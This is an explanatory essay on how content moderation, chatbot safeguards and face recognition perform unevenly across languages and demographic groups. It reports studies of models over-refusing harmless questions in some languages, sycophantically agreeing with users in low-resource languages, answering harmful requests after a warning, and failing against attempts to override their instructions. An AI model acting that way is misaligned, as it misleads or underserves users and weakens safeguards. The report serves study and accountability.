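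It is less clear that a lack of leverage was the cause. Many Spanish speakers in the United States vote, and advertisers want to reach them. High suggests, though her data can't confirm it, that Facebook may put its warnings where politicians will see them. She points to a Senate hearing on child safety in January 2024 at which the company described its search warnings. If she is right, Spanish speakers could have a vote and still get less protection, because senators and most of the American reporters who cover Meta will test the safeguard in English.

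Lien and Vishwanath examined what happens when reviewers can't read the language of a post. According to a leaked document, Facebook used Google Translate to turn borderline posts into English for English-speaking reviewers to judge. The researchers took four Mandarin phrases from that document, with the translations the reviewers would have seen. They asked Mandarin speakers in Taiwan whether the originals broke typical rules on hate speech, violence and sexual content, and asked English speakers in the US the same about the translations. They also included harmless sentences and dropped anyone who objected to two or more of these, which left 88 Mandarin readers and 175 English readers.

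Mandarin readers and English readers gave significantly different answers for three of the four phrases. An insult that tells someone to go and die was translated as "Monkey", and one that means "devious woman" was translated as "thief". Mandarin readers were more likely to find both objectionable, so a reviewer working from the English might have left them up. But another phrase, translated as "Die loyal fans", sounded worse to the English readers than the original did to the Mandarin readers.

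Bad translation may not explain all of this, because Taiwanese and American respondents could disagree about the same words even if the translation were perfect. The researchers wrote accurate English versions of the four phrases but didn't show them to anyone. Showing them to a third group would have separated the effect of bad translation from that of culture. Four phrases from a document about difficult cases also can't show how often the problem arises. Machine translation has improved since, and one of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed suggests that translating posts into English can still be the best available option for low-resource languages.

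Mandarin speakers are not scarce, so using English-speaking reviewers for Mandarin posts is still a choice about how much effort to make. Reviewers who did read Mandarin also often worked far from the people who use it. A Facebook policy manager said most were in Singapore, while much of the content came from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

### From reviewers to language models

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would give more of its content moderation to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside vendors. One of these vendors is Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, large language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026) cites these figures from the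 Financial Times in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

Meta says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, "far beyond" its earlier coverage of around 80 languages, and that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, they caught twice as much violating content as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), staff compare each system's decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers and switch to it only once it has consistently outperformed the existing methods. People still make the final decision when users appeal the disabling of their accounts.

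But in June, some Meta employees complained that the change was happening too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company had no adequate way to measure the models' performance, according to a summary of a Financial Times report in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta rejected the criticism. None of the complaints in that summary concerned particular languages. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that they shouldn't, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or even half of their former size, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected.

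These employees have seen the system at work, but they gave no error rates, and they may judge it harshly because their colleagues have just lost their jobs. Meta replied by repeating that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes "on average". Both sides could be right. For example, if human reviewers made 90 mistakes in widely used languages and 10 in rarer ones, and language models made 75 and 12 on the same posts, total mistakes would fall by 13% even though speakers of the rarer languages would face 20% more.

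There is some reason to expect a pattern like this, because the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also reports. Where those reviewers were few, or worked from translations such as "Monkey", their decisions are poor training data. According to heise, the training data included decisions on appeals, which are probably more reliable than first decisions, but there will be few of these in languages in which people seldom appeal.

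### Who gets to see the error rates?

Error rates for each language would settle much of this dispute. Facebook wrongly removed a Punjabi post that criticised a Hindu nationalist organisation in India, and in its 2021 ruling on the case the Oversight Board recommended that the company publish error rates by country and language for each of its rules. Meta replied that it was "assessing feasibility". In late 2023 it was still working on how to define the measures, according to a later Oversight Board decision.

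In another case, the Board asked Meta to publish its internal audits of hate-speech enforcement in a form that allowed comparison across languages or regions. Meta's update for the second half of 2025 lists the request as "in progress". The company had launched a first version of a new system for measuring precision and promised to share data with the Board as the system matured.

The figures Meta does publish are worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an "enforcement precision" of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, meaning roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives mistaken removals as a share of everything people post, which was less than 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. Neither figure counts hateful posts that stay up, which was the failure in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

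Meta also reported US results first here. It began a campaign against wrongful removals in January 2025 and initially measured its progress in the US. In August it announced that it had cut mistakes there by more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). It reported global precision a quarter later, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

Meta does provide more detail where the law requires it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have, and how accurate their automated moderation is, for each official EU language. One of these, Maltese, has about half a million speakers. Amharic has tens of millions, but no comparable law protects them. The smaller group gets the statistics because it has a regulator that can fine Meta, since data and market size can't explain the difference.

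Meta's answers to the Oversight Board show the same pattern. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump in 2021, the Board asked the company to report account restrictions by region and country. Meta now considers this request fulfilled and points to its EU reports, which cover the EU's member states. For Türkiye, it publishes information on its moderators' language skills. It says its disclosures about government requests are available "where feasible and mandated".

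Some checks depend on whether Meta finds the staff for them. After a case of homophobic violence in West Africa, the Board asked how accurately the company enforces its ban on exposing people as gay when that would put them in danger. Meta wrote that data support for this assessment "remains limited" and that it was weighing the work alongside "other company priorities". After a case from Sudan, the Board asked for a review of the training data for classifiers used to detect support for armed groups in videos. Meta says it has completed that review, found a broad spread of countries and worked on groups that had been underrepresented. It is sharing the details with the Board confidentially, so Sudanese users can't check them.

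### Could automation narrow the gap?

Despite these doubts, automation could help the people whom the old system neglected, since even a mediocre filter may be much better than none. Building a separate classifier for Oromo meant collecting Oromo examples and employing reviewers who might have little to do in quiet months. A language model that can already process some Oromo needs far fewer of both. In the terms of the earlier model, the price of the first unit of care (k) falls, so care becomes worthwhile for groups that are small or have little leverage. Meta says that the new systems can increase capacity "in any language based on need", which would have been valuable in Ethiopia in 2020.

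In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also list better moderation in low-resource languages among the possible benefits. They urge Meta to publish its test results so that the public can see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. They also write that Meta promises to cover 98% of languages, but the company's figure is for languages spoken by 98% of people online. A few hundred languages could account for nearly everyone online and leave thousands uncovered. If about six billion people are online, the remaining 2% would be some 120 million people.

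Haugen told the British lawmakers in 2021 that Facebook would say it supported 50 languages when most of them got "a tiny fraction of the safety systems that English gets". The new models could lead to a similar gap. Running a model in an extra language costs little, but someone who knows the language still has to check its decisions, and that costs about as much as before. A company that cares mainly about its own costs may extend the filter to every language but test it properly in only a few. The gap in effort would then be in checking safeguards rather than building them, and outsiders would find it harder to see.

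Staff cuts make this more likely. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) objects that the 8,000 people Meta laid off in May included members of its integrity teams, who deal with hate speech, incitement and organised disinformation. APC, an international network of civil-society groups, argues that the old moderation system already worked worst in markets that lacked the power to hold Meta to account, and it expects further cuts to hurt most there. That forecast depends on how well the AI models moderate posts.

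Another change could hurt the same people. Meta describes a company-wide shift "away from automated detection in favor of user reports". It still searches automatically for the most severe violations, but relies more on users to report others. This works better for people who can find the reporting menu in their own language and expect an answer. In Ethiopia, several of the people Amnesty interviewed had given up on reporting, so a drop in complaints there might mean that users have stopped trying, not that there are fewer hateful posts.

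### Same language, different treatment

Comparisons between languages cannot rule out that one language is harder to moderate than another. Events in Brazil's election campaign this autumn allow a comparison within a single language.

On 10 October President Lula's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Its evidence included a comment calling Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), which Meta's software had automatically translated as "future president". The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. Five days later the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied any bias. It then gave the court a list of 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its systems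 automatically restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. Prosecutors told the court that Meta still hadn't fully complied.

Automated mistakes also affect English speakers in the US. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in the middle of a national day of action. Meta restored the account that afternoon, but the coalition's administrators couldn't log in for several more hours.

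The two-hour guarantee in Brazil covers the candidates' advertising accounts, but not the account of a shopkeeper in Recife restricted by the same systems. The shopkeeper and the candidates all write in Portuguese, so scarce data and linguistic difficulty can't explain the difference. The candidates had a court that could fine Meta within days. The public also had more at stake in their accounts, since a week-long restriction can distort an election, and even a company that weighed everyone's losses equally would probably review those accounts first.

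Meta has long kept lists of accounts whose posts get an extra review before it removes them, to prevent embarrassing or harmful mistakes. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta separate the accounts it protects on human-rights grounds from those it protects as a business priority. At the end of 2025, Meta was still "assessing feasibility".

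## Are chatbots less safe in languages with little training data?

Chatbots, which use language models similar to those that now moderate posts for Meta, can fail their users directly. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b produced answers in Hausa that presented toxic local products as safe for people. A Hausa speaker who follows such advice has little leverage over OpenAI and may not even be a paying customer, because anyone can download the model and run it without the company.

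Chatbots are also a harder test of the leverage explanation than moderation is, because the benefit of safety training in English partly carries over to other languages. Where a gap remains, the developer may have lacked the data to close it, or may have settled for the safety that carried over from English.

### Why English safety training carries over only partly

Some languages make up far more of the text that a model first learns from than others. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb2, a public collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English. About 13% of the documents are in Russian and 7% in French, while all African languages together account for less than 0.5%.

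Safety training comes after the initial training and uses mostly English examples. A refusal learned in English will work in Hausa only if the model already processes a Hausa request much as it processes the same request in English. Models do this to some extent. Several studies in Lemofouet and colleagues' review suggest that refusals in different languages rely on a common structure inside the model, but that structure is strongest for languages with plenty of text in the initial training.

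The way models split up text may add to the problem. A model processes text in pieces called tokens, which its developer derives from a sample of text. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a rarer language may break into many fragments, each with little meaning. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between this fragmentation and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

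Researchers gave six small models prompts in 38 languages, each with two ready-made replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined. They then checked which reply each model rated as more probable. All six favoured the agreeing reply more often in five languages that developers almost never include in this kind of training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced languages. The gap ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points. The gap was no smaller on topics where agreement could do the most damage. For Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral ones.

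Some of this may be incomprehension, since a model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time. But guessing can't explain all of it, because several models picked that reply more than 70% of the time on the dangerous topics. The evidence about fragments is weaker. Languages with more fragments per word did show more sycophancy, but they also tend to have less training text. The researchers also counted anything between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese normally don't put spaces between words, so the count exaggerates fragmentation in the languages with the worst results.

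Larger and newer models also behave differently from one language to another. According to The Decoder, an analysis Anthropic published in July found that its Claude models were warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, with more affirmation and humour. In English and Russian, they more often questioned assumptions and corrected details. Some of the difference may reflect what counts as polite in each language, and Anthropic wasn't testing safety. But a Hindi speaker with a mistaken belief about a medicine needs the correction as much as an English speaker does.

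### What government institutes found

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and similar public bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The testers started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They translated these into nine other languages, from French and Japanese to Telugu and Swahili, producing more than 6,000 new translations. Two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, answered the prompts. People who knew each language judged an answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant.

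On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not disclose which model was Mistral Large and which was Gemma 2. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10–15% of the English result.

Scarce training data does not explain the details of these results well. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override a model's instructions. Only about half the answers to these attempts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one of the models, even though Japanese and Korean have a great deal of digital text. On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In one English example, a user asked how to find out discreetly where someone lives. The response included a warning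 that this could be illegal, followed by an outline of some ways to do it.

Both models date from 2024, and developers have released several generations since, so these percentages aren't a reliable description of today's chatbots. The institutes also ran most of the tests only once and had few annotators per language. Their findings about grading are less outdated than the scores.

### How automatic graders hide the loss

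Grading thousands of answers in ten languages takes a lot of skilled labour, so developers and researchers often have a second language model do it. Vij and colleagues found that such a grader disagreed with their human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The disagreement rate was no more than 5% in English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese.

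The grader most often failed to flag answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model said this was technically possible, gave some practical advice about the hair and recommended talking to a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer as factual and suitably cautious. The human annotator rejected it because, as a whole, it seemed to encourage testing someone without his consent.

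A grader that misses bad answers makes a chatbot look safer in every language, but it hides the gap between languages only if it misses a larger share in some than in others. In an invented example, a model gives 10 bad answers per 100 in English and 20 per 100 in Japanese, and the grader catches 9 of the English ones but only 10 of the Japanese ones. The developer sees failure rates of 9% and 10%, and so has no reason to spend more on Japanese.

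Graders can also overlook local facts, and translated prompts may not reflect them. Canada's annotators assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One of their prompts was meant to test respect for copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user there would have been harmless.

A later exercise in the same series tested *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks all involved fraud or the leaking of private information, and an agent passed if it refused a harmful task or handled a harmless one safely. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%.

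English was only slightly ahead, with a pass rate of about 40% for the two models combined, compared with roughly 35% across all the languages. The lead came entirely from the larger model. A difference of two percentage points amounts to only about three tasks, so chance could account for much of the ranking. The pass rates also combine safety with competence, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for technical reasons.

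The graders did worse than they had with chatbots. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, though Swahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the chatbot test. A developer who has checked a grader on one kind of task therefore can't rely on it for another. In Mandarin the graders were stricter than the annotators, which would make a model look less safe than it was.

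### Weaker protection and less helpful answers at once

Safety training can also fail people by making a model refuse harmless questions or answer them thinly. In August, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this loss in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four models with versions of the same models that lacked safety training. Both versions answered harmless questions that look risky, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. An automatic grader then chose the more helpful answer. For a language L, they define the *Safety Cost* as

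Cost(L) = P(the version without safety training gives the more helpful answer in L)

The extra Cost for speakers of a language is the Cost in that language minus the Cost in English. For Google's Gemma-3, the Cost was 17.5% in English and 38.6% in Thai, so the extra Cost for Thai speakers was 21 percentage points.

A value of 50% would mean that the two versions were equally helpful, so even in Thai the grader preferred the safety-trained Gemma more often than not. The word "cost" is therefore slightly misleading, since Thai speakers still had an advantage, though a smaller one than English speakers. Some of that advantage may have nothing to do with safety training, because the two versions differed a little in general ability. Yoon and colleagues tested for this with 300 ordinary requests that should not set off any safeguard. On these, Gemma's average gap between English and the other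 languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, so perhaps a third of the original gap reflects something other than caution about risky-looking questions. For Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap disappeared.

On the harmless questions that looked most dangerous, Gemma refused 22% of the time in English, 33% in Korean, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese. On less sensitive questions it rarely refused in any language, but its answers in the other languages gave fewer practical steps and covered less than those in English.

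Gemma refused more often in Arabic than in English, but it also gave more harmful answers. It answered 26 of 315 dangerous requests harmfully in Arabic, compared with 17 in English, and its Cost was 36.9%, about twice the English figure. Yoon and colleagues call this combination a double penalty, which arises when a model separates dangerous from harmless requests less accurately in one language than in another. A change in overall caution would only have traded one kind of error for the other, as moving a classifier's threshold does. Facebook's classifiers also made both kinds of error in Arabic.

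The results for all four models are much less uniform:

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai | Average extra Cost outside English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 5.4% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 3.5% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 3.2% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 | 7.9% | 12.7% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 8.9% | +0.6 |
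| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 6.7% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues write that speakers of other languages "consistently" bear a higher Cost than English speakers, but their averages support this for only two of the four models. With Meta's Llama-3.3, Cost hardly differed between languages, although protection was weaker in most of them. With Qwen3, Cost was lower in the other languages than in English. The researchers attribute this to safeguards that engage less often outside English, and Korean speakers did get more harmful answers than English speakers.

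An automatic grader, GPT-4.1, counted the harmful answers, so the institutes' warning about leniency also applies to the table. The helpfulness grader seems more dependable. When it and a native speaker of English, Korean or Chinese both picked a clear winner, they chose the same answer about nine times in ten. The extra Cost for Gemma and Qwen2.5 remained when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, but it fell to 13.3 and 8.0 points.

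### The material for training and testing safeguards

A developer who wants to improve safeguards in Hausa needs examples of dangerous requests, hateful posts or bad answers in Hausa. Many public datasets of such examples are advertised as covering a dozen languages or more. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked what 20 public safety datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili or French.

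TukaBench, a set of test prompts for African languages, contains prompts that were written in English, machine-translated and then corrected by native speakers, although they had a reputation for being composed by native speakers. In UbuntuGuard, another dataset, which is known for material by experts, the experts wrote only the English originals. Both papers explain this, so the misunderstanding affects people who rely on summaries.

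None of the 20 datasets has self-harm or sexual material originally written in Hausa or Swahili. Onuoha and colleagues found no self-harm material in Hausa, even in translation. People often speak about suicide indirectly, and a translation from English won't include the phrases that a Hausa speaker in danger would use.

The number of datasets also overstates how much material there is. TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were available for download. A collection of offensive Nigerian tweets was announced but never released. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets under different labels, so a model that does well on two of them hasn't passed two independent tests.

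UbuntuGuard allows a rare direct comparison because it translated the same English originals into Hausa and Swahili using the same process, with one native speaker per language checking 20 samples. It set a minimum score of 70 for translation quality. The Swahili policy documents, which set out what a chatbot may and may not do, scored 93.30. The Hausa policy documents scored 66.37, and UbuntuGuard released them anyway. The Hausa dialogues scored 93.31, so the problem was with the Hausa policy documents and not with Hausa in general.

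Each dataset in the audit had only one rater, and its authors think they probably missed some datasets. The audit also covers public datasets, mostly made by academics and volunteers. OpenAI and Google may have much better Hausa data in-house, or they may have none.

### Effort or data?

The UbuntuGuard case partly supports the scarce-data explanation. The same effort produced lower quality in Hausa, probably because machine translation has less Hausa to learn from. In the earlier model's terms, a unit of care removes less harm in Hausa (r is lower). But the makers could see the fault in their own measurements, and fixing it meant paying someone to retranslate the policy documents.

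Because of local effort, languages with little training data sometimes have safety datasets that languages with more training data lack. For example, researchers built a native Swahili dataset on political misinformation around an election, while Onuoha and colleagues found no native equivalent in French.

Developers' choices matter as well. Apart from English, Thai is the only language in Yoon and colleagues' comparison that Meta officially supports in Llama-3.3. Chinese has far more digital text than Thai, yet Llama gave 40 harmful answers out of 315 in Chinese and 28 in Thai, close to the 25 in English. The difference between Chinese and Thai could be luck, but that is less likely for the difference between Thai and Vietnamese, which had 51. Yoon and colleagues suggest that targeted work on supported languages explains the difference.

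Shah and colleagues saw something similar in two of their six models. Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M showed almost no extra sycophancy in languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, which the researchers class as low-resource. Both companies had invested in such languages. The same two models did far worse in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, where Sarvam-M had the largest gap of all six. The investment seems to have helped mostly in the languages it covered.

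The institutes' chatbot test is further evidence for this. In Swahili, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 differed by as much as 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. Both developers faced the same shortage of Swahili text on the web, although they may have collected different amounts.

General ability in African languages can also improve faster than the supply of text. Azime and colleagues report that on seven language and reasoning tasks, Google's Gemma 2 averaged 43.5 across 14 African languages, and Gemma 3, released less than a year later, averaged 52.6. The English score barely changed, from 80.6 to 79.5. Scores in African languages still trailed English by 27 points with Gemma 3 and by 14 points with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had the highest average in those languages. These models are now old, and the tasks don't measure refusals, but they test abilities that matter for safety, since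 a model that misreads a question about a toxic product can't answer it safely.

Scarce data makes safety more expensive in some languages, but developers have repeatedly shown that they can improve it considerably when they choose to. Their choice of languages therefore matters, and there is little evidence that it depends on speakers' leverage. Vietnamese has more speakers than Thai, so the number of speakers can't explain why Meta supported Thai but not Vietnamese. Differences in leverage don't obviously explain it either, and Meta may have expected more business in Thailand.

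The Chinese results fit the leverage explanation better. Chinese speakers have a lot of leverage over Alibaba, which answers to Chinese customers and regulators, and much less over Meta, whose apps China blocks. Alibaba's two models gave fewer harmful answers in Chinese than in English, while Meta's gave more. But Alibaba also has better access to Chinese text and many more Chinese customers, so this comparison can't separate leverage from data or revenue. Care for the home market also can't fully explain the pattern, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave even fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in Chinese.

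Developers have one reason to safeguard their models in languages whose speakers have no leverage over them. People who want to misuse a model can exploit weak safeguards in any language, and their victims may live anywhere, including the developer's home country.

### What developers report by language

Outsiders can't hold a developer to a standard they can't measure, and the obvious place to publish the figures is the system card, the document a company releases with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from this year, is one of the more informative. The company gave the model harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and the results differed very little between languages. Overall, 97.84% of the responses were harmless.

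This suggests the gap is now small for languages with a lot of digital text, at least on single requests like these. The test didn't include Hausa, Swahili or Amharic, so it can't show whether safeguards work in languages with little training data.

OpenAI has published more about ability in African languages. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that for GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI had professional translators put a test of knowledge and problem-solving into 13 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and published the scores for each one. OpenAI says the conversations in its safety tests for the same model "cover multiple languages". That is better than testing only in English, but a combined score, like Meta's worldwide figures, can hide poor results in one language.

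Onuoha and colleagues want developers who claim to have tested a language to state how much test material they had in it, where the material came from and who checked it. This would take almost no extra work for a company that already tests in that language. Extending the tests to a new language takes more. Someone has to translate the prompts, though OpenAI has already found translators for Yoruba, and someone has to read a good share of the answers because automatic graders often make mistakes.

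## Why does face recognition make more mistakes with some groups, and has the gap closed?

Face recognition already has the kind of figures that Onuoha and colleagues want for languages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tests face recognition algorithms that developers send it and publishes each one's error rates by sex, age and region of birth. The results show large gaps between groups and can be used to check some of the explanations for those gaps.

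### From two photographs to a score

To compare two photographs, a program first finds the face in each. A neural network then converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template, which should depend on who the person is and not on lighting or pose. The network learned to do this from many photographs labelled by identity, usually of different people from those it will later have to tell apart. The program then gives the two templates a similarity score and reports a possible match if the score reaches the match threshold.

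The score is not a probability. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others one from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to its tests. What a threshold means in practice depends on how often pairs of different people reach it. This is the *false match rate*:

FMR(T) = pairs of different people scoring T or more ÷ all pairs of different people

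Groups have different false match rates when their scores are distributed differently. In an invented example, two different people from group A score 0.20 on average, and two from group B score 0.30. Both groups' scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.60, the program wrongly matches about 1 pair in 32,000 in group A and 1 in 740 in group B. The average scores differ by only 0.10, but group B's error rate is 43 times as high because the threshold is far in the tail of both curves, where a small shift in the average greatly changes the number of pairs above it.

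A threshold of 0.70 would give group B the same false match rate that group A has at 0.60. But most systems apply one threshold to everyone because they can't adjust it to the person in the photograph. Raising it to 0.70 for everyone would reduce false matches in group B but cause more misses in both groups. If group B's scores also run higher when both photographs show the same person, group B will have more false matches than group A and fewer misses. NIST calls a difference in error rates between groups a *demographic differential*, a term it considers more precise than "bias".

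### The study that tested something else

Face recognition has two main uses. *Verification* compares two photographs, for example to unlock a phone or check a passport, and a false positive lets in an impostor. A *database search* compares one photograph with every photograph in a collection, and a false positive points to the wrong person. *Gender classification* labels the person in a single photograph male or female. It isn't face recognition, because it doesn't compare the face with another or produce a similarity score.

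*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of unequal errors in face software, tested products that classify gender. In two collections of photographs that researchers commonly used to test such software, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could do badly on darker faces and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of photographs, of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted these by a skin scale that dermatologists use and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The products got the gender wrong for up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but never for more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

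Parker (2020), writing for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, complains in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that reporters treated the 35% as a discovery about facial recognition when the study "did not even assess this technology". He is right, and NIST's own scientists had already made the same point. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, add that some people suspected underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people were the cause, and that IBM's researchers later found that skin type by itself had little effect on the classification. The NIST scientists still took the study as a warning that a person's group can have a sizeable effect on face software and that developers differ a great deal. They then tested whether the same was true of recognition.

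### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American visa and immigration applications, border crossings and police mugshots. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. The comparison between countries alone involved 195 billion pairs of photographs, and they applied the same threshold for a match to every pair.

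False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. False positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as high for women as for men, and were also higher for children and the elderly. In the American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians.

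Parker replies that these ratios look alarming because the underlying rates are tiny. Of 116 algorithms that NIST ran on mugshots, only four had a false match rate above 1% for any group. One algorithm wrongly matched black women ten times as often as white men, but that meant 0.1% of comparisons instead of 0.01%. He also questions some of the data. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, whose largest ethnic group is closely related to Somalis. Mislabelled photographs could cause such a difference, since a correct match between two pictures of one woman would count as an error if they were filed under different names. Mislabelling may well explain the Somali rate, but it can't also explain the high rates across West Africa and East Asia.

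Miss rates show that careful photography can help. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest miss rate of any group. In hurried photographs taken at the border, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates than others. Grother and colleagues attribute the contrast to image quality, although they note that the time between photographs might also have affected the mugshot results. In the late 1990s, the FBI asked NIST how police should photograph suspects, and the resulting standard explicitly accounted for both dark and light skin. Suspects have little leverage over the FBI, but the police themselves need photographs that are not too dark to identify people.

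Grother and colleagues write that "a prime incentive" for developers who enter NIST's tests is to lower the overall miss rate. Misses annoy the customer who bought the system, whereas a false positive in a search for shoplifters or terrorists mostly affects a stranger. The leverage explanation therefore predicts a much wider gap between groups in false positives than in misses, which is what NIST found. But the mathematics of thresholds could produce the same pattern, because false positives lie in the tail of the score distribution, where the ratio between two groups' rates easily becomes large. Customers who use verification to guard a building also have good reason to worry about false positives.

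Developers' ignorance became a weaker explanation for the gap after 2017, when NIST began giving developers of verification algorithms their results by group. NIST hoped they would correct the differences, but two years later most algorithms still had them.

### How large is the gap now?

NIST's current search test uses a database of about 350,000 people photographed at the US border. The testers search it for people who aren't in it and count how often an algorithm returns a match anyway. For each algorithm, they set the match threshold so that about 1 in 500 searches for Eastern European women return a false match, and apply the same threshold to everyone.

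The table gives approximate results for three of the 38 algorithms in NIST's chart from December 2025. Clearview AI is an American company that sells to police forces, and the French company Idemia is among the leaders in NIST's search tests. The rates measure how often searches wrongly returned someone of the same sex and region of birth.

| Group (people in the database) | Clearview AI | Idemia | Megvii |
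|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European men (17,000) | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Eastern European women (28,000) | 1 in 400 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| East Asian women (94,000) | 1 in 16 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 400 |
| South Asian women (63,000) | 1 in 30 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| West African women (11,000) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 80 | 8 | 60 |

The gap has not closed, but its size depends heavily on which algorithm a buyer chooses. With Idemia's algorithm, even the worst-affected groups face only one false match in 200 searches.

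The makeup of the database also affects these rates. A person is most likely to be mistaken for someone of the same sex and origin, so the more such people the database contains, the more chances for an error. Dividing Clearview's rates by the number of people from each group in the database changes which group fares worst. In a single comparison, West African women have the highest risk of error, roughly 100 times that of Eastern European men. If the database held as many West Africans as East Asians, West African women would fare much worse than they do in the table.

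In verification, error rates can differ hugely between groups even when the risk is small. NIST's guide reports that an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics wrongly matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate about 220 times as high. But if the algorithm is used to unlock a phone, such an error requires an impostor who resembles the owner in age, sex and origin to try to get in, which most phone owners will never face.

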